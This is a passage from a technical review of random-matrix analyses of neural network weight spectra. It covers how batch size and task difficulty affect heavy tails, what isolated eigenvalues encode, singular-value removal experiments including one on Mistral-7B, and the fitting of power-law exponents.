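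The accuracy result may not hold at the smallest batch sizes. According to the paper, test accuracy "actually increases for extremely small b", where b is the batch size, and then gradually decreases as b grows. If this describes the plot from left to right, accuracy peaked at a batch size above 2, and the runs with the heaviest tails were not the most accurate.

The heavy-tailed label at batch size 2 is also less certain than the one for AlexNet's middle layer. In the pooled histogram, the bulk almost touches the isolated eigenvalues and the curve's bend has changed, which Martin and Mahoney describe as "consistent with" a heavy tail. But the largest eigenvalues vary from run to run, so pooling ten runs can make a few isolated eigenvalues look like a continuous slope.

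### Large batches also meant less training

The experiment changed only the batch size, but batch size also affects how far training gets. A full run of 100 epochs makes 10,000 updates with batches of 500, while a run with batches of 16 makes that many in just over three epochs. The batch-16 run needed a few epochs to leave the random-like shape, so a random-like layer at batch size 500 may be at an earlier stage of the same progression.

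Training accuracy supports this suspicion. It was roughly flat up to a batch size of about 100 and fell beyond that, so the networks trained with the largest batches had learned their training examples less well than the others. This can explain their lower test accuracy without a theory of regularisation.

The evidence is better for batch sizes below 100. As the batch size shrank in this range, training accuracy hardly changed, so unfinished fitting cannot explain why the spectrum went from bleeding-out to heavy-tailed and test accuracy mostly rose. But smaller batches also allowed many more updates and made each one noisier, because it averaged over fewer examples. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

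Martin and Mahoney write that one would have to decrease the learning rate "by an extraordinary amount" to compensate for large batches. But a lower rate would make each update smaller and leave a large-batch run even less trained. The usual practice is to raise the learning rate with the batch size. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that very large batches can work if one adjusts the learning rate so that training effectively takes more steps.

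### Batch size and task difficulty in later experiments

Later experiments have confirmed that smaller batches push spectra away from the noise law. Hodgkinson and colleagues repeated the MiniAlexNet experiment, but continued each run until the training loss fell below 0.01 or 200 epochs had passed. The layer was still random-like at a batch size of 1,000 and had lost rank at a batch size of 5. The trend therefore does not depend on stopping the large-batch runs early, and very small batches can take a layer past the heavy-tailed shape into the one the theory regards as over-regularised.

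Their rerun does not isolate the batch size, however, because they set the learning rate to 2 divided by the batch size, which gave 0.002 for batches of 1,000 and 0.4 for batches of 5. The noise in training grows roughly with the learning rate divided by the batch size, a ratio that varied by a factor of 250 in the 2018 experiment and 40,000 in the rerun.

Meng and Yao (2021), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, varied the difficulty of the task as well as the batch size. They kept the learning rate at 0.01, trained for 248 epochs and sorted spectra into three types: light-tailed (close to the noise law), transitional and heavy-tailed. One set of experiments used artificial data in which each class was a cloud of points around its own centre. They set the difficulty by changing the average distance between centres divided by the spread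 of the clouds. Spectra had heavy tails when the classes overlapped heavily and returned to the noise law as the classes moved apart.

In one layer, with eight classes and batches of 64, the tail was heavy up to a ratio of about 1.6 and light from about 4 upward. With batches of 256, it was light at every ratio. Difficulty and batch size therefore both affect the tail, at least at this learning rate. More classes also made heavy tails more likely at the same ratio.

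Meng and Yao then trained three networks on real images. At a batch size of 16, they list the results as follows:

| Network | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Light-tailed, 99% test accuracy | Heavy-tailed, 64% |
| MiniAlexNet | Light-tailed, 99% | Heavy-tailed, 76% |
| VGG11 | Light-tailed, 99% | Heavy-tailed, 81% |

Their more detailed description is less clear-cut, placing LeNet and MiniAlexNet on MNIST in the transitional type at this batch size, and LeNet on CIFAR-10 in the transitional type for most other batch sizes. The two datasets still differ, and larger batches moved the CIFAR-10 spectra closer to the noise law.

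In the 2018 comparison of old and new networks, LeNet5 had isolated eigenvalues and AlexNet had heavy tails, but LeNet5 was trained to read digits and AlexNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A LeNet trained on photographs can also develop a heavy tail, so part of the difference that Martin and Mahoney attributed to size and age probably came from the task. Size may still matter, since Martin and Mahoney's small three-layer network had isolated eigenvalues after training on CIFAR-10, and Meng and Yao found heavier tails in wider layers.

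The classification is not always reproducible. For the 4,096 by 384 layer of MiniAlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, Martin and Mahoney described a bulk with 9 or 18 eigenvalues outside it, while Meng and Yao described a heavy tail. Meng and Yao trained for longer, which may explain the difference, but they also used fewer categories and a different rule for assigning them.

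A heavy tail did not always accompany good generalisation either. On the artificial data with heavily overlapping classes, Meng and Yao found that networks with heavy tails had overfitted, learning accidental details of the training examples. They devised a rule that stops training once the spectrum has moved a set distance from the noise law for three consecutive checks. On these data, test accuracy was much higher at that point than at the end of training, even though training accuracy was still increasing. On CIFAR-10, the rule saved training time but slightly reduced accuracy. They conclude that one cannot tell whether a heavy tail reflects useful regularisation or overfitting without knowing the quality of the data.

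### Heavy tails without small batches

If small batches produce heavy-tailed spectra through the noise they add to each update, training without that noise should not produce them. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows how noisy updates can give individual weights a heavy-tailed distribution, with heavier tails for smaller batches. It does not prove that this effect carries over to the spectra of weight matrices, which is a serious gap if real weights do not have heavy tails.

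Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, removed the noise by training a two-layer network with all 2,000 artificial examples in the batch for every update. The targets followed a simple rule involving a single direction in the data. The researchers updated only the first layer, a 1,500 by 1,000 matrix, and then fitted the output weights on fresh data.

With a large enough learning rate, the first update produced an isolated eigenvalue. Further updates of the same size blurred the gap between it and the bulk, and the spectrum passed through bulk decay to a heavy tail. This happened with both plain gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the size of the update for each weight. Heavy tails appeared sooner at higher learning rates. With Adam, one appeared after ten updates at a rate of 1 but took up to 10,000 at 0.1.

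This experiment supports the idea that the shapes appear in order during training, which the 2018 paper had only sketched. It also shows that a heavy tail can form without small batches or noisy updates. The network is much simpler than any in practical use, and noise may still contribute to heavy tails in real training. Kothapalli and colleagues found a range of learning rates that gave both a heavy tail and good generalisation, but they say it is unclear whether heavy tails are necessary for generalisation.

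*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) had already reported a related result for artificial data. Depending only on the training method, the spectrum barely changed from its starting shape, became a bulk with one isolated eigenvalue, or developed a heavy tail. The heavy-tailed networks had the lowest test error. In a harder example, where the answers depended on five directions in the data, the trained matrix had both five isolated eigenvalues and a heavy-tailed bulk. The two features can therefore occur together, although the 2018 scheme places them in separate phases.

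Two papers from September 2026 study when the heavy tail appears. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* counts the updates between the first isolated eigenvalue and the first heavy-tailed spectrum. One run may develop a heavy tail at step 5 and another at step 190, and both may end with similar tails, so the final spectrum does not show how quickly the tail formed. The analysis treats a run that ends without a heavy tail as incomplete, because the tail might have appeared later. The same might be true of the random-like layers in the batch-size experiment. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* proves a law for the time of onset under full-batch Adam, in an idealised model with Gaussian data. It explicitly does not claim that Adam must produce heavy tails in general.

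The explanation is less complete for training with ordinary random batches. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) model the weights as a random matrix that changes with every noisy update. They call the origin of the structures that training leaves in weight spectra an open problem.

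## How isolated eigenvalues arise and what they hold

The origin of the first isolated eigenvalue is known exactly in a simple network, though no one can yet derive the full spectrum that ordinary training produces. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analysed a two-layer network after a single training step on its first weight matrix.

### A single training step

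Each column of the first weight matrix holds the random starting weights of one hidden neuron. The neuron applies a smooth function such as tanh, and a random output weight scales the result. The training inputs are also random, and a fixed target function computes their labels (the correct answers).

The training step shifts a neuron's weights by an average over all the examples. Each example contributes its input multiplied by three numbers: the error in the network's answer, the neuron's output weight and the slope of tanh at the neuron's current value. Before training, the network's answers are close to zero, so the error is almost equal to the label. The slope varies across neurons and examples, but these differences largely average out and leave the same constant everywhere.

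Every neuron therefore moves along the same line, given by the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, and its output weight determines how far it moves. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, and Ba and colleagues proved that the whole update is very close to such a matrix when there are many examples.

The new weights are then noise plus a rank-one signal, and the learning rate sets the signal's strength. Once the signal passes the detection threshold, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and the rest of the spectrum does not change.

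The label-weighted average also picks up chance patterns in the examples. If c is the strength of the target's linear part, m² the average squared target value, d the number of inputs to the network and n the number of examples, the squared strength of the signal is proportional to

c² + (d/n) × m².

Only the c² term comes from the target's true direction. The other term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The table applies the formulas of Ba and colleagues to a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 tanh neurons. The target projects the input onto one direction and sets negative results to zero. With the noise variance scaled to 1, the bulk edge is at 4.

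| Training examples | Learning rate | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap with the target's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2 | 4 (the edge) | 0 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 4.7 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 10.9 | 0.59 |
| 40,000 | 8 | 8.3 | 0.80 |

With ten times as much data, the isolated eigenvalue is smaller, but its eigenvector is closer to the target's direction. An isolated eigenvalue can also come entirely from sampling error. If the target is the absolute value of the projection, it has no linear part, so c is zero. With 4,000 examples and a learning rate of 8, the largest eigenvalue is about 8.0, nearly the same as in the last row, but its eigenvector has no overlap with the target's direction. The size of an isolated eigenvalue therefore does not show whether its eigenvector is aligned with the target.

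Ba and colleagues also measured how the step affects prediction error, after refitting the output weights on fresh data. For activation functions like tanh and a target with a linear part, the step reduces the error at any learning rate above zero, including rates too low to produce an isolated eigenvalue. But at learning rates like those in the table, the network cannot beat the best linear formula. That takes a much larger learning rate, one that grows with the square root of the number of neurons. In this model, then, the network can improve somewhat without an isolated eigenvalue, and an isolated eigenvalue does not guarantee that the network has learned the non-linear part of the target.

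### Full training runs

*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* trained a similar two-layer network on the same data at many learning rates, each time until the training loss was below 0.00001, and again found a threshold in the learning rate. At low rates the largest eigenvalue stayed at the bulk edge, and its eigenvector barely aligned with the target's direction. At high rates an eigenvalue separated from the bulk, and its eigenvector lined up with that direction. All of these networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly, so the isolated eigenvalue marked a different way of fitting them rather than a closer fit.

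In this setting, an isolated eigenvalue was associated with better generalisation. Training with random batches at a learning rate of 0.1 left the spectrum unchanged and gave a test error of 0.369. At a learning rate of 22, the spectrum had one isolated eigenvalue and the test error was 0.238. A simplified model that treats the network as linear in its weights had an error between the two, at 0.319. A network with a heavy-tailed spectrum, trained with Adam, had the lowest error, at 0.211.

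The heavy-tailed network's advantage also seems to depend on the directions of its eigenvectors. When the target depended on five directions in the data, the researchers compared those directions with the eigenvectors of the 100 largest eigenvalues. The match was much closer for Adam than for plain gradient descent or random batches, and they conclude that a heavy tail helps only if its eigenvectors line up with the directions the target depends on. One cannot check this alignment from the eigenvalues, or from the weights alone if the target is unknown.

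### Class means

Real classification tasks have several classes, and each can add its own direction. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, traced isolated eigenvalues to class means, which are averages of some quantity over all the training examples in a class.

Training on one example changes a layer's weights by the outer product of the layer's input and the error signal sent back from the output. Papyan found that the average update for a class is approximately the outer product of the class's average input and its average error signal. That product is a rank-one matrix, so ten classes give about ten rank-one signals.

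Papyan tested the idea with a procedure he calls a knockout. He removes the directions of the class means from the matrix and plots the spectrum again. If the isolated eigenvalues disappear while the bulk stays in place, he attributes them to the class means. In networks with eight layers of weights, this happened for the layer outputs. There were as many isolated eigenvalues as classes, and the largest came from the mean over all classes. These eigenvalues were further from the bulk in deeper layers, where the network separates the classes better. Papyan also attributes isolated eigenvalues in weight matrices to class means, and the bulk to variation within classes.

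This may explain some counts in earlier experiments. In Martin and Mahoney's MiniAlexNet, trained on ten classes, one layer had nine eigenvalues far from the bulk. But their other fit gave 18, and a count close to the number of classes is weak evidence without a knockout. Papyan's method also relies on judging by eye whether a feature of the plot has disappeared, and it needs labelled training data.

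Class means probably don't account for all the non-random structure in trained weights. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found that about 14% of the singular vectors (roughly 146 of 1,024) in the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 looked non-random, though the dataset has only ten classes.

### Testing which parts still look random

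Thamm and colleagues based their spacing test on the fact that singular values of a random matrix avoid each other. A 2 by 2 symmetric matrix shows why: its two eigenvalues are equal only if the diagonal entries are equal and the off-diagonal entry is zero, which requires two coincidences at once. For large random matrices, the gaps s, rescaled to average 1, closely follow the density

P(s) = (πs/2) × exp(−πs²/4).

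Under this law only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than 0.1. If the values were independent of each other, 9.5% would be.

Thamm and colleagues compared the observed gaps with this curve using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. In one 512 by 512 layer, the p-value was 0.40, meaning that gaps drawn from the expected distribution would show a difference at least this large 40% of the time. The p-values for the other networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. In a related test, they counted how many singular values fall in windows of a given width. In the trained layers, the variance of this count grew only logarithmically with the width, as it does in random matrices, whereas for independent values it grows in proportion to the width.

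These tests do not detect learning. Thamm and colleagues trained networks whose weights moved a lot, a moderate amount or hardly at all, and the singular values passed the tests in every case.

Their test of singular vectors is more informative. It uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare each vector's entries with a bell curve, which has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044, for a vector with 512 entries. The p-values average about 0.5 for random vectors, and in the trained layers the average dropped for vectors with the largest singular values.

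Two quite different methods put the boundary between random and non-random vectors in nearly the same place. In the 1,024-neuron layer with 146 non-random vectors, the p-values fell outside the normal range above a singular value of 2.3, and the fitted Marchenko-Pastur noise curve ended at about 2.

As an exception to this pattern, the vectors of the smallest singular values also deviated from the bell curve where the weights had moved a lot. The same happened in a convolutional layer of MiniAlexNet, but that result is less reliable because the layer had only 300 singular values.

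A high p-value means only that the test found no departure from randomness. The copied random network is an extreme case, but Thamm and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with its output scores multiplied by five, so that tiny weight changes were enough to fit the data. Researchers call this lazy learning. The network classified 50.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%, yet the second hidden layer's spectrum barely changed and its singular vectors looked random.

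When Thamm and colleagues put the starting weights back into that layer, accuracy fell to 42.3%. The layer had therefore learned something that added about eight percentage points of accuracy, but neither its singular values nor its singular vectors showed it. The change became visible only when they subtracted the starting weights, which left a low-rank part on top of a random bulk. This subtraction is not possible for a downloaded model that comes without its starting weights.

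### Removing singular values from image networks

In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow directly tested which singular values a network uses. They set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, then rebuilt the matrix and measured accuracy again. In one convolutional layer of MiniAlexNet, training accuracy held until they had removed about 90% of the singular values. Test accuracy in MiniAlexNet, AlexNet and VGG19 also depended only on the largest singular values.

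They then shuffled some of the training labels, so that the network had to memorise wrong answers as well as learn the real pattern. With all labels shuffled, training accuracy dropped sharply once they had removed more than 30% of the singular values from the same convolutional layer. They conclude that the largest singular values hold the rule that generalises and the intermediate ones hold memorised labels. The vectors of those intermediate values pass the test for randomness, so here too random-looking directions carry information, although it is useless for new images.

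If memorised labels are stored separately from the rule, removing them should improve test accuracy. In a network trained with 40% of its labels shuffled, setting about 90% of the singular values to zero raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 points. Also shrinking the large singular values, to correct for the noise inflating them, raised the gain to as much as 6% in networks with label noise. With 20% of the labels shuffled, the average gain was only about 1%.

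The researchers chose how many singular values to remove by checking accuracy on 2,000 held-out images, so the method is not data-free. It also failed on networks trained far beyond perfect training accuracy. As the researchers removed singular values from these networks, accuracy dropped sooner and did not rise first, which they interpret as a sign that the rule and the memorised labels had mixed in the spectrum. In VGG19, filtering slightly improved accuracy on the images used for tuning but not on a separate test set.

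Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, removed singular values during training instead. Every few epochs they fitted a noise edge with BEMA and deleted a growing share of the singular values below it. Accuracy barely changed immediately after each deletion, which supports the view that these values held little information. With further training, the pruned networks reached about 98.5% test accuracy on MNIST digits, compared with 70% to 85% for networks without pruning.

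This gain is large in large part because the unpruned networks were a weak baseline. Even LeNet5 reaches about 99% on MNIST, and the unpruned networks fit their own training data poorly. In one pair of networks, the training loss was 1.32 without pruning and 0.015 with it. Pruning therefore helped the networks fit the training data, and the results give little evidence about the generalisation gap. Berlyand and colleagues also warn that deleting all the singular values below the edge can leave a network unable to learn enough.

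### The removal test on Mistral-7B

Language models offer a much larger test. Most are transformers, whose layers each use an operation called attention to combine information from different words. Attention relies on four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) studied these matrices in 11 models.

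In August 2026 they reported an experiment on Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, in which they set all 112,458 singular values above their estimated noise edge to zero. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, fell from 0.814 to 0.256, and its score on the exam questions of MMLU fell from 0.627 to 0.269. Guessing gives 0.25 on both tests.

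The result depends on how Dewage and colleagues set the edge. They estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. They then multiply this variance by (1 + √γ)², as in the usual edge formula. For a square matrix γ is 1, so the edge is at twice the median.

For a square noise matrix whose true edge is 4, the median eigenvalue is about 0.65, which puts the estimated edge at only 1.3. About 31% of the eigenvalues of pure noise lie above that, and they hold about 72% of the total squared weight. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their formula differs "slightly" from the exact median, but for square matrices it gives a variance one third of the true value.

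The table compares the average number of singular values per layer that they flagged in Mistral-7B with the number this rule would flag in pure noise of the same shape.

| Matrix | Size | Flagged in pure noise | Flagged in Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 by 4,096 | about 1,290 (31%) | 1,511 (37%) |
| Output | 4,096 by 4,096 | about 1,290 (31%) | 1,450 (35%) |
| Key | 1,024 by 4,096 | about 140 (13%) | 341 (33%) |
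| Value | 1,024 by 4,096 | about 140 (13%) | 212 (21%) |

Over the model's 32 layers, the rule would flag about 91,000 singular values in noise, four fifths of the number removed. The key matrices stand out most clearly, with more than twice the count expected from noise. Most of the others in the table are only modestly above the expected count.

The same problem affects another finding in the paper. Newer models save memory by using smaller key and value matrices, and Dewage and colleagues report that the number of outliers in value matrices drops at least sixfold as a result. But the number would drop ninefold in pure noise when a matrix shrinks from 4,096 by 4,096 to 1,024 by 4,096, because the rule flags fewer values in a smaller, less square matrix.

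The control experiment does not settle whether the flagged values are special. Dewage and colleagues set an equal number of randomly chosen singular values below the edge to zero in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, and its HellaSwag score fell only from 0.760 to 0.710. However, the control matched the number of values and not their squared weight. Removing the flagged values from Mistral-7B took out about 87% of the squared weight of the query matrices and 85% for the output matrices. By the same paper's figures, the control removed only about 7% to 11% in each kind of matrix. The two experiments also used different models.

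However, in one control, zeroing 7,013 randomly chosen singular values below the edge in LLaMA-3's value matrices cut the MMLU score from 0.660 to 0.254, although these held only about 15% of the matrices' squared weight. Removing 47,676 such values from the output matrices lowered the score by 0.054. Each result comes from a single random selection, so the contrast could be partly luck, but the drop for the value matrices is hard to reconcile with a bulk that is mostly noise. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the bulk contains some learned structure and that the outliers hold the "dominant" part. The collapse of Mistral-7B shows that the model needs the largest third of its singular values, but it would probably need any third that held so much of the weight.

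### Small singular values in language models

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, divided each spectrum into ten equal groups, so they did not have to decide where the edge lies. Working mainly with Pythia, a research language model, they removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type and measured the increase in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text.

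Removing the largest tenth did the most damage for every type of matrix. Surprisingly, in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately after the attention step, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the intermediate groups.

A small singular value can carry information when the weight matrix is not square. In a random matrix with unequal sides, all the singular values lie above a positive lower edge, whereas a square random matrix has many near zero. If training pushes a singular value below that edge, the layer has learned to suppress a particular direction in its input. A count of isolated eigenvalues above the bulk misses this.

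Staats and colleagues supported this reading by comparing each layer's singular vectors with the main directions in which its inputs vary. The overlap was high for vectors whose singular values lay above or below the noise range, and low for those within it. In Pythia, vectors with large singular values showed this overlap within the first 1,000 updates, while those with the smallest values showed it only late in training.

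Attention output matrices provide a useful check on the Mistral study. In the tenth block of a Llama model with eight billion weights, Staats and colleagues found that the output matrix stayed within the noise range and had no notable overlap with the inputs. In a closely related Llama model, Dewage and colleagues counted an average of 1,490 outliers per output matrix. The low edge probably accounts for most of the difference.

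Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, changes the role of small singular values. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing the smallest tenth afterwards caused a severe drop. They conclude that fine-tuning stores much of what it learns in the directions of the smallest singular values. The comparison is not entirely even, because only a model that trains after the removal can make up for the loss.

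### Why damage from removal does not measure generalisation

If removing part of a network lowers its accuracy, the network depends on that part, but the part may not have learned anything in training. Staats and colleagues demonstrated this with two image networks, one fully trained and one whose first two layers were frozen at their random starting weights. When they removed singular values making up 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network, the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing, while the fully trained one still reached 50% accuracy. The frozen layers mattered because the later layers had learned to work with those particular random matrices.

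In their experiment with lazy learning, removing the smallest 20% of singular values hardly affected a normally trained network but clearly reduced the accuracy of a lazy one, whose weights had stayed close to their random initial values. A network can thus be sensitive to losing its small singular values because it learned little in them.

Removal tests also compare parts of a single network, but a signal of generalisation has to distinguish networks that generalise well from those that don't. Even a network that generalises badly must store what it has learned somewhere. In the experiments with shuffled labels, the singular vectors for the largest singular values looked almost as far from random when 40% of the labels were wrong as when none were. They looked only somewhat more random when every label was random and there was nothing to generalise.

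Thamm and colleagues trained three networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the training method, with the same three methods they had used for the spacing test. The network whose weights moved the most had the largest number of large singular values and reached 52.7% test accuracy. The one with moderate changes had fewer and reached 55.2%. The lazy network had almost none and reached 50.4%. The number of large singular values separated the lazy network from the other two, but the network with the most of them was not the most accurate.

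## Measuring a heavy tail, and the dispute over power laws

Since heavy-tailed layers have no isolated eigenvalues to count, Martin and Mahoney compare their tails. They treat each tail as a power law, a density proportional to λ^(−α), and use the exponent α to measure how heavy it is. Doubling the eigenvalue cuts the density to a quarter if α is 2 and to an eighth if α is 3, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Researchers who fit the same layer get the same α, but they disagree about whether the tail is a power law and how much that matters.

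### Fitting the exponent

The obvious way to find the exponent, fitting a straight line to the histogram on logarithmic axes and reading off its slope, can be badly wrong. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested it on 10,000 numbers generated from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The line gave 1.39 with bins of equal width and 1.19 with bins that widen towards large values. Their preferred method, which Martin and Mahoney adopted, picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable, and it gave 2.50.

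Suppose that n eigenvalues lie at or above a cut-off λ_min. Above the cut-off, the density of the power law is (α − 1)/λ_min × (λ/λ_min)^(−α). Multiplying the densities of all n eigenvalues and taking the logarithm gives

n ln(α − 1) − n ln λ_min − α × Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min).

This expression is largest when n/(α − 1) equals the sum, so the estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min).

For a toy tail of four eigenvalues, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with a cut-off of 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. They add up to 4.16, so the estimated α is 1 + 4/4.16, or about 1.96. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, here 0.48, so four values give only a rough estimate of α.

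In a real layer nobody knows where the tail begins, so the procedure also has to choose the cut-off:

1. Take each eigenvalue in turn as the cut-off and ignore everything below it.
2. Compute alpha from the remaining eigenvalues.
3. Find the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (the gap used in the test of that name) between these eigenvalues and the fitted power law.
4. Keep the cut-off with the smallest distance, and the alpha that goes with it.

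For the toy tail, the results are:

| Cut-off | Eigenvalues in the tail | Alpha | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.96 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.44 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.89 | 0.50 |

The procedure keeps the cut-off of 1. If the values came from a true power law, every cut-off would give the same alpha, apart from chance variation. Here alpha rises with the cut-off, but four values are too few to tell whether the rise is due to chance.

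The formula returns an exponent for any set of numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore treat the fit as only the first of three steps. The second step is to generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fit each of them in the same way. The p-value is the share of these data sets that lie further from their own fit than the real data lie from theirs, and a power law remains plausible only if the p-value exceeds 0.1. The third step compares the power law with other distributions. Passing every step shows only that the data are consistent with a power law. Alpha comes from the first step, so a score can use it even if the other two steps were never done.

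### Three classes of heavy-tailed random matrix

Martin and Mahoney interpret alpha by modelling heavy-tailed layers as random matrices. They sort these matrices into three classes by the tail exponent μ of their entries, with boundaries at μ = 2 and μ = 4.

A rough argument shows where these boundaries come from. One very large entry w produces an eigenvalue of X of about w²/N. The probability that an entry exceeds t falls as t^(−μ), so the probability that its square exceeds s falls as s^(−μ/2). The density of the square therefore falls as s^(−1−μ/2), a power law with α = 1 + μ/2. Across all N × M entries, the share of eigenvalues that arise this way is proportional to N^(1−μ/2). For a matrix of fixed proportions, the largest of them scales as M^(4/μ−1).

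- With μ below 2, the share does not shrink as the matrix grows, and the whole spectrum follows a power law with α = 1 + μ/2, between 1 and 2. Even matrices of moderate size fit this formula well.
- With μ between 2 and 4, the share shrinks but the largest eigenvalue still grows. At μ = 3, a matrix four times as long and wide has half the share, and its largest eigenvalue is about 1.6 times as large. In a matrix of ordinary size, the fitted alpha can be far from 1 + μ/2.
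- With μ above 4, even the largest of these eigenvalues shrinks, so in a very large matrix none of them gets past the bulk edge. In a smaller one they blur the edge.

A real layer can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed weights, as Martin and Mahoney acknowledged in 2018. One can build such a matrix W by combining a heavy-tailed list of singular values with random singular vectors. Each entry of W is then a sum of many contributions, so no entry has to be extreme. Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, goes further, saying that the weights are generally not heavy-tailed unless the layer has overfitted.

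### The limits of the estimator

Martin and Mahoney warn that the method works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. In *Power Laws in Deep Learning*, Martin tested this by fitting sets of 1,000 numbers generated from known power laws. The estimates were too high for exponents below 1.5 and too low for those above 3.5. He suspects this is because the formula ignores any upper limit on the values. When he reshaped convolutional layers into ordinary matrices and fitted them, many had very high exponents, and he could not tell whether the cause was the layers, the reshaping or the estimator.

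Converting alpha into μ adds further error. Martin and Mahoney estimated alpha for 2,000 by 1,000 random matrices with known μ. The estimates followed 1 + μ/2 up to μ = 2, departed from it substantially between 2 and 4, and were unreliable above 4. The departure also changed with the size and proportions of the matrix.

Their estimates for AlexNet show the difficulty. The last dense layer has an alpha of 3.02, but they matched it to a μ of 2.5, for which the formula gives an alpha of 2.25. They also put μ at no more than about 2.5 for the first layer, although its tail is much heavier (alpha 2.29). For the middle layer, they give an upper bound on μ of about 3 in one place and a value of about 2 in another. Alpha is therefore more trustworthy than μ.

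### The exponents of 2018

Martin and Mahoney fitted the dense layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The results were:

| Networks | Layer | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | First, middle and last dense layers | 2.29, 2.25, 3.02 |
| VGG, six versions | First dense layer | 2.04 to 2.32 |
| VGG, six versions | Middle dense layer | 1.95 to 2.19 |
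| VGG, six versions | Last dense layer | 2.07 to 3.03 |
| DenseNet, four versions | Only dense layer | 3.32 to 3.45 |
| ResNet, five versions | Only dense layer | 3.34 to 3.57 |
| InceptionV3 | Side branch and final layer | 5.26, 4.48 |

They also fitted 82 layers from language models. Across both kinds of network, more than 80% of the layers had an alpha between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others were below 6. They concluded that most of the spectra belong to the class with μ between 2 and 4, where μ is a different quantity from alpha.

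The agreement across such different networks is striking, but small differences within the table mean little. ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152 have alphas of 3.54, 3.57 and 3.52. Each comes from a matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues, so even if the tail included all of them, the standard error would be about 0.08. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes the eigenvalues are independent, and those of a single matrix are not. All three estimates lie just above 3.5, where the method starts to give values that are too low.

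Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with the exponential, stretched exponential, log-normal and truncated power law distributions. A truncated power law is a power law multiplied by e^(−cλ), which makes the density drop faster beyond eigenvalues of about 1/c. It was the best fit for ten of the VGG layers, and the plain power law was the best fit for all the other layers in the image models.

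The ten layers are also the ones with the heaviest tails. The comparison favoured the truncated version in every layer with an alpha below 2.19 and the plain one in all the rest. The plain power law therefore does worst in the layers that, according to the theory, are its best examples.

### Hill plots and p-values

Thamm and colleagues studied the same kind of tail without assuming a single exponent. For each eigenvalue λ, they computed the share of eigenvalues larger than λ and the slope of this share against λ on logarithmic axes. They then averaged the slope over 20 neighbouring eigenvalues. The resulting Hill plot is flat, at a height of −(α − 1), wherever the tail follows a power law.

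In the toy tail, all values are at or above 1, 75% are at or above 2, 50% at or above 4, and 25% at or above 8. On log-log axes, the slopes between these points are −0.42, −0.58 and −1, so the curve bends downward throughout, but the fit describes it with a single alpha of 1.96.

Thamm and colleagues found no flat region in a layer of a small CIFAR-10 network or in AlexNet's middle dense layer. In VGG19's last dense layer, the slope was about −1 for intermediate eigenvalues and about −2 for the largest, corresponding to alphas of about 2 and 3. The curve for a convolutional layer of MiniAlexNet fluctuated around a straight line, but they did not count this as evidence of a power law.

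They also ran the second and third steps of the Clauset procedure, with 2,500 artificial data sets per layer. They rejected the power law if the p-value was below 0.05 or if the truncated version fitted significantly better.

| Layer | Alpha | P-value | Truncated version significantly better | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network, second hidden layer | 2.51 | 0.002 | Yes | Rejected |
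| MiniAlexNet, second convolutional layer | 2.14 | 0.96 | No | Not rejected |
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 2.29 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, middle dense layer | 2.25 | 0.0004 | No | Rejected |
| AlexNet, last dense layer | 3.02 | 0.999 | No | Not rejected |
| VGG19, first dense layer | 2.27 | 0.001 | No | Rejected |
| VGG19, middle dense layer | 2.19 | 0.0007 | No | Rejected |
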